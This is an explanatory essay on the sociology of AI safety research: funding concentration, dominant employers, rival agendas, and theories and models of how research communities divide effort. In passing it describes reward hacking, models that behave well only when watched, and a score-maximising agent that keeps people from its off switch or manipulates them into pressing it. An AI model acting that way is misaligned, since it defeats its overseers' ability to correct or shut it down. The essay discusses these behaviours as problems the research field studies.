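# How AI safety research communities organise: concentrated funding, few employers and the plurality of research agendas

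## AI safety as a research field, and what plurality and concentration mean

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, on subjects ranging from the mathematics of rational agents to tests of whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb. They disagree about what the central problem is, and the field has no founding treatise or standard textbook to settle the question. One grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and a few AI companies employ many of its researchers. Whether rival lines of work can survive under those conditions depends on how the field organises itself as well as on the quality of the ideas.

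### What counts as AI safety

The simplest definition of AI safety, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?*, counts a project as part of the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This covers studies of racial bias in face recognition as well as studies of whether a future system might resist shutdown. Many researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that governs how they apply the term, and the second is narrower. Many researchers and organisations reserve "AI safety" for catastrophic harm from future systems, up to human extinction. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical arguments and many governance proposals, whatever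 their aim.

Even people who study the field from outside follow its habit of identifying safety research partly by where it comes from. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled its set of safety papers by adding work from 35 labs and some individual authors to an existing collection.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should be defined by its aim of reducing harm. They compare a community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with one that considers only catastrophic harms and one that accepts only engineering methods. The two restricted communities reject some useful projects without assessing them, so they can be expected to prevent less harm. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's approach, work on catastrophic harms would lose its automatic priority but keep any priority it earned on the merits. In practice, they want research on social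 and catastrophic harms to share the same venues, and they want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The unrestricted community does better partly because the argument assumes that someone in it already has a good estimate of how much harm each project would prevent. This assumption is the argument's weak point, because real safety researchers disagree about those estimates. A real community therefore has to rely on somebody's guess, and often it will be the funder's.

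Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, is less concerned about the lack of a definition, and treats "AI safety" as an idea loose enough for several communities to share without agreeing on its meaning. But this looseness has practical consequences, because a model could count as safe under SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at mass casualties and large financial damage, and still fail to meet the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also covered discrimination.

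"Alignment" is a narrower term than "AI safety". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses it for the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values, even in the worst case. The arguments about funders and employers mostly concern people who work on alignment and on catastrophic risk more widely.

### A short institutional history

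The field began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. By MIRI's account (2024), it first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, including the "rationality" movement, and much alignment research is still posted on that movement's web forum, LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The field has relied on a few patrons almost from the start. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders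 of these early years.

Two things then brought in money and people, according to the history by Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. One was the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) from 2012, and the other was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. In the same year Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated part of the worry in terms that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about "accidents" and listed five problems:

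- avoiding side effects;
- avoiding reward hacking, where a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend;
- supervising a system when good feedback is too expensive to give often;
- exploring safely while learning;
- coping with conditions unlike those in training.

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) credits the paper's proposed experiments with structuring much of the later alignment literature. That makes the paper the closest thing the field has to an authoritative text, one that members treat as settling what the problem is and what counts as a good answer. It still falls some way short, because a list of open problems gives people a place to start but leaves them free to disagree about what a solution would look like. Nine years after the paper, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from a survey of the field called the Shallow Review of Technical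 AI Safety, gave a different list, of thirteen problems, and labelled it "noncanonical".

DeepMind and OpenAI hired safety researchers early and offered them more resources and prestige than a university could, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a magazine whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (April 2026) cites a New Yorker investigation which reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams, "superalignment" and "AGI readiness". OpenAI announced its fellowship for outside researchers within hours of that report. Independent nonprofits also formed outside the companies and universities, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates the most capable models. In 2023 the British and US governments set up safety institutes. The British one, now the AI Security Institute,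 also makes grants, and its Alignment Project had supported 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

### Research agendas, and three that disagree

A research agenda is a line of work with its own statement of the problem, its own methods and its own reason to think success would help. The *Shallow Review*, an annual survey that Arb Research compiles with money from Coefficient Giving, describes agendas in much this way. A typical entry gives the aim, the general approach, the problems it addresses and a "theory of change", which is the argument that success in the lab would lead to a safer world. The field's disagreements are about these arguments. Iterative alignment, for example, is the companies' standard practice of adjusting a model using feedback on its output. Its theory of change consists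 mostly of assumptions, each of which somebody in the field rejects: that progress will be smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to reach than alignment, and that deceiving people at the first attempt will be hard for a model.

**Interpretability** researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Early work by Chris Olah and colleagues found units that detect curves and units that detect dog heads. Researchers hope that examining a system's internals would reveal whether it behaves well only while people are watching, which no test of its behaviour would catch. They differ over how much they need to understand. Some want a complete account of the mechanism, while others, whose programme appears in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), settle for light tools that solve a particular safety problem now. Dan Hendrycks, who directs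 the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for full mechanistic work "misguided", and Transformer quotes him attributing it to the leadership of Anthropic and to associated grant-makers.

**Proof-based alignment theory** starts from the view that nobody will understand trained networks well enough in time, and that people first need a mathematical account of what an intelligent agent is. MIRI's "embedded agency" work is the best-known example. Burden et al. summarise a typical result by Nate Soares and colleagues, derived without experiments, about a machine that maximises a numerical score and has an off switch. If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the machine does best by keeping people away from the switch; if shutdown scores higher, it does best by getting them to press it. If the designers make it indifferent between the two, it does best by taking large gambles and forcing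 a shutdown whenever one goes badly. The standing objection is that such theory takes too long to develop. Burden et al. judged in 2023 that it would probably come too late if deep learning led fairly directly to superintelligence. Agent foundations, the wider family of such work, has since shrunk to under one per cent of safety papers by the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026).

**Stopping development** is the agenda that MIRI moved to. Its leaders came to think it "very unlikely" that alignment research would succeed soon enough to prevent human extinction, and in 2023 they made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI their first objective. Much of this work is persuasion, but it meets the definition because it has a problem statement (too little time), methods, and a reason to think success would help. It also has an audience among politicians, as Soares says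 that about six members of Congress came through a single briefing in Washington, in an interview quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (October 2026). *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title than MIRI does, since MIRI argues that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, not that alignment is impossible.

These three cannot all be right about where effort should go. MIRI says most of the field either works on problems beside the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away, a description that covers a good deal of interpretability. But in a footnote to MIRI's strategy document, a staff member, Lisa Thiergart, argued that research remained the institute's real advantage. A reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of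 them shared similar basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. That is a good argument, and it applies to any field that judges a problem by the results of a few like-minded people.

### Plurality, variety and fragmentation

Plurality means several agendas that disagree on substance, each with enough people and money for a real test. Both halves of the definition matter.

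*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) best demonstrates that the disagreements are substantive. The paper distinguishes three ideals that all go by the name "alignment". One is a system that reliably does its task, another is a system that does not worsen society's ills, and the third is a system that does not pursue its own aims against human interests. Money spent on one ideal can set back another. For example, a method that makes language models state fewer falsehoods would advance the first ideal, and it would serve the second by reducing misinformation. But a researcher worried about takeover may object that the method also makes a possibly hostile system more competent, and therefore more dangerous, unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

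The field looks weaker at testing its claims. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with one coder, though even the upper end of its confidence interval puts the share of papers citing any such test at only 27.8 per cent.

Variety of topics is much easier to achieve than plurality, because research on many topics can still rest on one assumption. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature and found work on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examined the conditions under which different alignment techniques would fail, and found that all but one shared the weakness that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Three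 safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they share a single cause. The two approaches with the fewest failure modes also had a high "safety tax", an added expense or loss of performance that companies in a race are unlikely to accept. Employers' incentives could therefore favour techniques that fail together.

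Fragmentation is the opposite problem, in which groups differ and ignore one another. AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, are close to this. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) puts homophily, the tendency to stay within one's own group, at 83.1 per cent across the two literatures, with a handful of authors and papers supplying most of the contact between them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of how the two camps deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Disengagement and compartmentalised coexistence are forms of fragmentation. Confrontation is unpleasant but compatible with plurality, because people who attack an agenda have had to read it.

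### Concentration and dependence

Funding concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. The crudest measure is the largest funder's share. The Herfindahl index includes every funder by adding up the squares of their percentage shares. It runs from near 0, with many small funders, to 10,000, with only one. If the largest funder gives 55 per cent and nine others give 5 per cent each, the index is 3,025 + 225 = 3,250. If a single other funder gives the remaining 45 per cent, it is 3,025 + 2,025 = 5,050. The largest share is the same in both cases, but an applicant rejected by the largest funder has nine others to try in the first case and only one in the second. Any funder with more than half the money puts the index above 2,500 on its own.

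How concentrated the field looks also depends on whether one counts funders, who own the money, or grant-makers, who decide who gets it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, made the fortune behind Coefficient Giving, but his wife, Cari Tuna, has led the giving since 2011, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the British institute's Alignment Project and said its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. If that holds, the gift added a funder without changing the number of people who choose projects.

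A grantee's dependence is the share of its budget that no other funder could replace if its main funder left. An institute that gets 80 per cent of its income from one source, but could find three-quarters of that elsewhere, has a dependence of 20 per cent. One that gets half its income from a source nobody would replace has a dependence of 50 per cent. Accounts show how much income comes from the main funder, but dependence has to be estimated by guessing what other funders would do. Wealth in a country doesn't guarantee replacement funding. China has 539 billionaires, yet ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has "basically no money" because the rules on philanthropy make independent organisations hard to fund.

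Funding, jobs, access to the most capable models and the computing power to study them can all be concentrated among a few organisations. According to the magazine Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips, and developers keep most of the top models closed. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told the magazine that many researchers feel they must join a company to do relevant work, though some company employees report having little more access than academics. OpenAI acknowledges that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research.

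The three example agendas have different vulnerabilities. Interpretability needs access to a model's internals, so closed models hurt it most. Proof-based theory needs little beyond salaries, but it has no product to sell, so it relies on philanthropists and public grants. The campaign for a halt to development depends on donors, because a company that trains frontier models is unlikely to employ people who campaign against training them. If one large grant-maker changed its mind, it could therefore seriously damage theory and the campaign for a halt while barely affecting a company's interpretability team.

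Losing an agenda is not always a bad sign, because a field has to drop some agendas to learn anything. MIRI, for example, wrote in 2020 that the research push it had begun three years earlier had "largely failed". Sociological theory, formal models, the histories of other fields and the records of this one all bear on whether an agenda lost its people and money because it did badly in a fair test, or because the few who control funds, jobs and AI models gave up on it before anyone could know whether it worked.

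## How research communities hold together without a shared text: sociological theories

Sociologists of science have usually credited common training, personal contacts, shared equipment or a common source of money, rather than agreement, with keeping a research community together. Whether rival agendas last long enough to be tested depends partly on which of these bonds the community relies on.

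### Common examples and common methods

The best-known account is the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which argues that scientists learn their trade from exemplars, solved problems that a field uses as models for later work. A physics student becomes good at mechanics by working through the pendulum, the inclined plane and the orbiting planet, rather than by memorising Newton's laws. Eventually a new problem starts to look like one of the old ones. Two physicists with this training can disagree about what a force is and still solve the next problem in the same way.

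Students meet most of these exemplars in textbooks. Kuhn pointed out that science students read few original works before they begin research, whereas students of philosophy or sociology read conflicting authors from the start. Before textbooks became common, researchers took their problems and methods from classics such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's treatise on chemistry. Those books were authoritative texts, and in Kuhn's account their authority came from achievements that others could copy and extend.

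Kuhn thought rival schools were typical of a young science. Before Newton, each writer on light started again from the foundations and chose the phenomena that suited them. Kuhn argued that once one group solves a striking problem, it attracts students, the other schools shrink, and the profession ignores anyone who holds out. AI safety has introductory courses and reading lists, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed problems without solving them, so it gives researchers no solution to model their work on. On Kuhn's account, the field should keep its many agendas until its first unmistakable success. He said very little about money, so his account is little help if a funder makes one agenda dominant before then.

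For *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed molecular biologists and the particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. By an epistemic culture she means the practices and equipment through which a group comes to know things and to accept that it knows them. The physicists worked in very large collaborations and spent much of their time studying their own detector, because they could not interpret a signal until they knew how the instrument distorted it. The biologists worked in small groups, and when a procedure failed they usually tried a variation instead of investigating the failure.

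People who share an epistemic culture can disagree about a result and still agree on what would settle it. This suggests that AI safety researchers should cluster by method more than by opinion. The rival camps within interpretability both run experiments on trained networks, so each can in principle produce evidence that the other has to take seriously. A theorist working on embedded agency proves theorems about idealised agents, so such experiments may give her no reason to change her mind. However, Knorr Cetina compared two established fields and did not ask what happens when researchers from both cultures have to apply to the same funder.

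### Personal contacts and shared objects

Diana Crane argued that personal contact holds a research specialty together. In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), she studied sociologists who worked on how farmers adopt new techniques, and mathematicians who worked on finite groups. In both specialties, a small core of productive researchers were in touch with one another and linked to most of the rest through teaching, collaboration and informal contact. This core, the "invisible college", is not a formal organisation, but newcomers tend to enter the specialty through its members, who provide continuity as other researchers come and go.

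Crane also proposed a life cycle for specialties: rapid growth once a core has formed, then specialisation and controversy, then decline as the problems run out. The evidence for this cycle is weak, because straight lines or exponential curves fit most of her growth data about as well as the S-shaped curve it requires. She also wrote very little about what her researchers disagreed over, which limits what her work can show about rival agendas. But the mechanism implies that if the core holds similar views, newcomers will pick up those views along with their contacts, and the field risks narrowing even if no funder intervenes. The reader who told MIRI that alignment's few original thinkers had similar assumptions was describing a college of this kind.

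Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) explained how people can cooperate without sharing even a circle of acquaintances. They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, who funded the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted data for a theory of how environments drive evolution, and trappers wanted payment. Grinnell gave the collectors standard forms and strict instructions for preserving an animal and recording where they had caught it. A specimen prepared this way was useful to everyone, whatever they thought it was for. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

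The term "AI safety", as Wang describes it, closely fits the idea of a boundary object. A benchmark can also be one, since one researcher may read a rising score as growing reliability and another as growing danger. Boundary objects explain how groups that disagree can keep working together, but not which groups will still have jobs in ten years. One patron and one director largely decided what the museum collected.

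### Movements and rival schools

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats a new line of research as something like a political movement. Its members organise to change what a field does, and the movement lasts for a limited time. Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are dissatisfied with the dominant approach. It is more likely to succeed, they argue, if it can get money, jobs and equipment, if it has places where members can spend a long time with potential recruits, and if members present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

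The theory reached AI safety early, when Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Scott Frickel for the institute's website (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Muehlhauser asked who might put such research to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who want to redirect their field, and compared the theory to a recipe still under development. He rejected the belief that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but the ones that win have champions who build alliances.

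AI safety fits the theory well. It had prestigious critics in Bostrom and Russell, patrons, a web forum and several institutes where recruits could meet members, and a paper that restated the worry for machine-learning researchers. But this is weak support for the theory, because almost any successful field will have had some prestige, some money and somewhere to meet. A more useful implication is that if a movement needs resources and has to present its ideas in terms that appeal to whoever holds them, then all the movements in a field with one dominant funder have to appeal to that funder.

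Randall Collins estimates how many intellectual positions coexist in creative periods. He traced networks of teachers and pupils among philosophers in Europe, Asia and the Islamic world over more than two thousand years. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002), he writes that creative periods have at least two recognisably different positions, more typically three or more, and rarely as many as six. On his blog, he gives the range as three to six.

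His explanation is that intellectuals make their names by opposing one another, and that their colleagues can follow only a few lines of opposition at once. A single school has nobody to argue with and stagnates. When there are more than about six schools, some fail to recruit students and disappear in the next generation, even if their ideas are good. When Schopenhauer lectured in Berlin in 1820, hardly anyone noticed him because Hegel and the other German Idealists already had people's attention. He found an audience in the 1850s and 1860s, after opinion had turned against Hegel.

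Collins argues that when a new source of support appears, such as the German research university around 1800, the people it supports soon divide into rival schools rather than settle on a single doctrine, because there is now room for several. Schools that are losing support tend to merge, as the rival pagan philosophies of late antiquity did while the Christian Church was building its own schools. If this holds for AI safety, rapid growth should produce splits, and a funding crash should produce alliances between people who now criticise each other.

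Collins also describes what happens when each school has an independent income. In late medieval Europe, the Thomists, Scotists and nominalists each controlled universities and kept their opponents out of the professorial chairs. They criticised one another acutely for generations, and none of them gave way. Rival thinkers were friendlier when they all depended on the same base of support, as Muslim and Jewish scholars did at the small courts of Islamic Spain. Separate funding helps preserve a plurality of agendas, but it can also keep an agenda alive however badly it does. AI safety needs agendas that survive long enough to be tested and then respond to the result.

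The figure of three to six is open to some doubt. Steve Fuller objects that Collins's method only reproduces the view of philosophy held by its present winners. Collins ranked philosophers by how many pages later histories give them, and a history has room for only so many schools, so the upper limit of six may partly reflect how histories are written. Collins also leaves open how far his law applies to the modern natural sciences, which settle their controversies faster. Experiments could settle some questions in AI safety within months, but the field's arguments about extinction look much more like philosophy.

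### Whitley on dependence and uncertainty

Richard Whitley's theory deals most fully with concentrated resources. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), he compared fields along two dimensions. **Mutual dependence** is how much researchers need one another. Functional dependence is how much they must build on others' results and methods, and strategic dependence is how much they must persuade others that their problems matter. **Task uncertainty** also has two sides. Technical uncertainty is high when methods give unreliable or hard-to-interpret results, and strategic uncertainty is high when people disagree about which problems are important.

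Different combinations of uncertainty and dependence produce different kinds of field. Management studies has high uncertainty and low dependence, so researchers work independently and the field is a loose collection of projects. British social anthropology also had high uncertainty, but posts and reputations depended on the heads of a few schools, and those schools became distinct and durable. Whitley called this arrangement a "polycentric oligarchy". It comes close to plurality, but its drawback is that junior researchers have to belong to somebody's school.

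Whitley took up concentration directly in the opening chapter of his and Gläser's *The Changing Governance of the Sciences* (2007). The chapter examines how governments evaluate university research, especially in "strong" systems, where leading scientists regularly publish rankings of departments and funding follows the ranks. Whitley argues that evaluators who have to rank everyone need a common standard, and that they will take it from the field's current leaders. Once researchers know the standard, they become less uncertain about which problems count as important. Working on anything else then becomes riskier, especially for junior researchers who need a job, and he expects the variety of goals and approaches to fall.

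Whitley expects a strong evaluation system to have its full effect where one or two agencies supply the funds and researchers need a new grant for every project, since a failed project then soon leaves them without income. He expects a weaker effect where there are many funders with different aims. A university with its own endowment can also fund unfashionable work, although it may choose not to. The funders' aims matter as much as their number, because a researcher whom one agency has turned down gains little from a second agency with the same standards.

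Whitley describes an exception that applies when no school controls the key resources. In that case, the leaders of rival schools may agree, openly or tacitly, to treat each other's standards as equally good. Each school then judges its own work, and the divisions within the field become more settled. Psychoanalysts in London reached an agreement of roughly this kind in 1946.

### A founder's writings and two training courses

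Psychoanalysts had authoritative texts, which AI safety researchers lack. Sigmund Freud's writings defined the problem and what counted as an explanation, and an analyst accused of error could appeal to them. If authoritative texts prevent a plurality of approaches, psychoanalysis should have had very few.

Psychoanalysis in London had two schools, and later three. Melanie Klein had developed new views of infant development and new techniques for treating children and adults, and by the late 1920s analysts in Vienna and Berlin already disagreed with the British about them. In 1938 Freud fled to London with his family. After he died there, his daughter Anna and many of her continental colleagues stayed, so both camps now belonged to the British Psychoanalytical Society. According to Steiner's *Controversial Discussions (Anna Freud-Melanie Klein)*, the members had to decide whether Klein's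 views were compatible with classical psychoanalysis or whether the profession should expel her.

The Society tried to settle the matter by argument. It required the Kleinians to set out their theory in four papers, which Susan Isaacs, Paula Heimann and Klein presented in 1943 and 1944. Participants sent in written comments on each paper and then debated them over eleven meetings, according to the British Psychoanalytical Society's *Beginning of the 'Controversial Discussions'*. Most fields never examine a disputed agenda this thoroughly, but the discussions did not produce agreement. Both sides saw themselves as Freud's heirs, and his writings were extensive enough to support more than one reading.

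The members also argued about who would train the next generation. King and Steiner (1991), in *The Freud-Klein Controversies 1941-45*, the documentary record of the dispute, give the training of candidates a section of its own, with memoranda from several of the leading analysts. The eventual settlement dealt with training and left the theory alone. Sylvia Payne, Anna Freud and Klein agreed its terms, which appear in the British Psychoanalytical Society's *The 'Controversial Discussions' are concluded in the establishment of three groups*:

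- One committee would select, train and qualify all students.
- Students would choose between Course A and Course B, and Anna Freud's group would run Course B as it wished.
- Everyone would attend the same lectures, except those on technique.
- In the third year all students would attend clinical seminars by teachers from both courses.
- A student's first supervisor would come from the student's own group. For Kleinians and for students on Course B, the second would come from a "Middle Group" that belonged to neither camp.

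These rules gave each rival a supply of students that the other could not cut off. They also guarded against fragmentation, because every student heard teachers from the other course, and the students most committed to one side had a supervisor from outside it.

Rival schools of psychoanalysis survived within one society in London, but New York analysts handled dissent differently, although both groups had Freud's writings. In 1941 the New York Psychoanalytic Society stripped Karen Horney, who had criticised Freud's account of women, of her role in training analysts, and she left to found a rival association. Whitley cites Dutch philosophy, a field with no authoritative text, where research styles seem to have grown more alike once funding depended on central evaluations of international excellence. Control over training and money explains these three outcomes better than the presence or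 absence of a shared text does.

Three cases are not many, and London had other advantages. Steiner partly credits the British analysts' cultural background, and the Middle Group was large enough to mediate. The shared text may even have helped, since neither side could leave without seeming to give up its claim to Freud. Still, the London case shows that a field can have an authoritative text and rival schools at the same time. The lack of such a text therefore does little to protect AI safety's agendas, and their access to posts, students and money probably matters more.

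The settlement's one large gap was that it provided no way to end a school that turned out to be wrong. It allowed the rival schools to continue, much as separate universities had done for the Thomists and the Scotists, but made no progress on the scientific question beyond the eleven meetings.

### Where AI safety falls

AI safety has very high strategic uncertainty in Whitley's terms, because its researchers disagree even about which harms matter most. Technical uncertainty is also high, but it varies between problems. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they have no reliable way to show that a system that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had real power. The lack of independent replications in Navaie's sample also suggests high technical uncertainty.

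Functional dependence between agendas is low, because a proof about idealised agents does not use interpretability tools and a campaign for a treaty needs neither. Functional dependence is higher among people who experiment on the most capable models, because they need access and computing power that a few companies control. Strategic dependence is high nearly everywhere. Because there is one dominant grant-maker, most independent researchers have to convince the same small group of people that their problem matters, and those who fail have to convince an employer.

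A field with high strategic uncertainty and high strategic dependence can support several rival schools if each has a leader with money and posts to give out. Where a single body controls most of the resources and applies one standard, Whitley's theory predicts that uncertainty about what matters will fall without any new evidence, because researchers risk too much by acting on an unpopular answer. In AI safety, agendas that Coefficient Giving and the frontier companies find convincing should therefore gain researchers, and others should lose them, starting with junior researchers. The number of topics could still rise.

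The prediction could fail in two ways that the theory allows for. Whitley's mechanism requires evaluators to apply a common standard, but a grant-maker can fund several schools and judge each by its own standard. The companies and the grant-maker may also want different things, which would give researchers two audiences to choose between. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be an agenda that kept recruiting young researchers for a decade even though both the main grant-maker and the companies considered it mistaken.

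### Chosen cases and missing numbers

All these theories rest on cases that their proponents chose, usually because something interesting had happened. Frickel told Muehlhauser in an interview that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and that he was still looking for a way to identify and code movements systematically across disciplines. Without a systematic survey of this kind, nobody can say how many movements failed despite having money, prestige and good meeting places. The review *Governing Science* comes to a similar conclusion about research on how governance affects the content of science, and calls for systematic comparison to establish what causes what.

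The theories are also hard to tell apart by their predictions, because each can explain the decline of agent foundations. The agenda may not have fit funders' standards (Whitley), too many schools may have been competing for attention (Collins), or students may have left for a rival with better results (Kuhn). Only Kuhn's explanation would mean that the agenda lost on its merits, and the decline alone does not show which explanation is correct.

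None of the theories gives effect sizes, either. Whitley's chapter states whether each feature of a national research system would strengthen or weaken the consequences of evaluation, but not by how much, and it gives no threshold below which there are too few funders. Its forecast would be the same for fields with Herfindahl indices of 3,250 and 5,050.

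## Formal models of how researchers and funders divide effort

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of research communities, which supply the numbers that the sociological theories lack. A modeller can prove that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions and, by changing the assumptions one at a time, find out which of them the conclusion depends on. Only evidence about a real field can show whether the field meets those assumptions, and some of the best-known results depend on conditions that few real fields would meet.

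### Ten researchers and two agendas

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a day in 1787 when the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of combustion by 51 to 49 in the morning, and an experiment at noon reverses the odds in favour of Lavoisier's new chemistry. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would work on phlogiston in the morning and on Lavoisier's theory in the afternoon. Each chemist would be reasonable, but the profession would be badly run because nobody would be checking the theory that was slightly behind.

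A small example shows how much this can cost. Suppose ten researchers can choose between agendas A and B, exactly one of which is right. A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each researcher on the right agenda has a 0.2 chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, and researchers on the wrong agenda have no chance. If n people work on the right agenda, they all fail with probability 0.8ⁿ. With n researchers on A and the rest on B, the community therefore succeeds with probability

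0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% |
| 9 | 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 64% |
| 7 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |

The split does better because of diminishing returns. A tenth person on A adds only 1.6 percentage points to the community's chance of success, since the other nine would probably have solved the problem anyway if A were right. The first person on B adds 8 points. Kitcher's general formula for curves of this shape gives the best number of researchers for A as (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the total number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that A and B are right, and k measures how quickly extra people raise an agenda's chance of success. Here k is about 0.223, which gives 5.9. With ten researchers, it is best to assign at least one to B unless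 A is more than seven times as likely to be right. With twenty researchers, A would have to be about 69 times as likely.

Splitting also protects the community against misjudging the odds. If the researchers have them backwards and B has the 0.6 chance, putting everyone on A succeeds only 36 per cent of the time, while the six-to-four split still succeeds 65 per cent of the time. An even split succeeds 67 per cent of the time whichever agenda has the better odds. Because people in AI safety disagree so much about which agenda is promising, this protection is probably a better argument for plurality in the field than the small difference between 67 and 68 per cent.

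However, no individual has a reason to move to B. A researcher who wants to solve the problem personally has a 12 per cent chance on A (0.6 × 0.2) and an 8 per cent chance on B, so all ten choose A.

Kitcher resolves this by assuming that the researchers are selfish. Suppose there is one prize for the solution, and everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to win it. If all ten work on A, each has a 5.4 per cent chance of the prize, but one who moved alone to B would have an 8 per cent chance. So researchers leave A until seven remain, with a 6.8 per cent chance each, and three are on B, with 6.5 per cent each. The community settles there because anyone who then moved would lower their own chance. With this split it succeeds 67 per cent of the time, which is nearly the best it can do.

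Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost nothing to anyone who makes it second, however talented or hard-working they are. Strevens compared this priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards researchers according to how much they each add to their project's chance of success. In the ten-researcher example, Marge would produce exactly the six to four split. But somebody would have to calculate everyone's contribution, whereas a community can apply the priority rule by finding out who was first. Strevens argues that the priority rule is especially suitable where a second success would bring society little extra benefit. In such cases it is better to put more effort into the more promising project, and the priority rule directs more effort there than Marge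 does.

### Where the argument for splitting breaks down

In the models so far, the first person on an agenda is the most useful. Kitcher also considered agendas that need a critical mass, where the first few people add little, the next few add a lot, and later arrivals again add little. In his example, a fraction x of a full team realises 3x² − 2x³ of the agenda's prospects.

Suppose that a full team of five people is certain to solve the problem if it works on the right agenda. Two full teams, one on each agenda, would always succeed, while ten people on A would succeed 60 per cent of the time. But if all ten start on A, the prize no longer gives any of them a reason to switch alone, because a lone defector to B would have about a 4 per cent chance of winning it, against 6 per cent for staying. Two people who moved together would have a 7 per cent chance each. Kitcher therefore saw some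 value in laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they change their minds. A grant-maker who pays for a whole team on a neglected agenda can have the same effect.

If a full team is ten people, however, the advice reverses. Putting all ten on A succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a six to four split succeeds only 53 per cent of the time because both groups are understaffed. A small field that divides itself among many agendas may test none of them. The best division therefore depends heavily on the size of the smallest useful team, which the model does not supply. That size surely differs between theoretical work and research on the most capable models.

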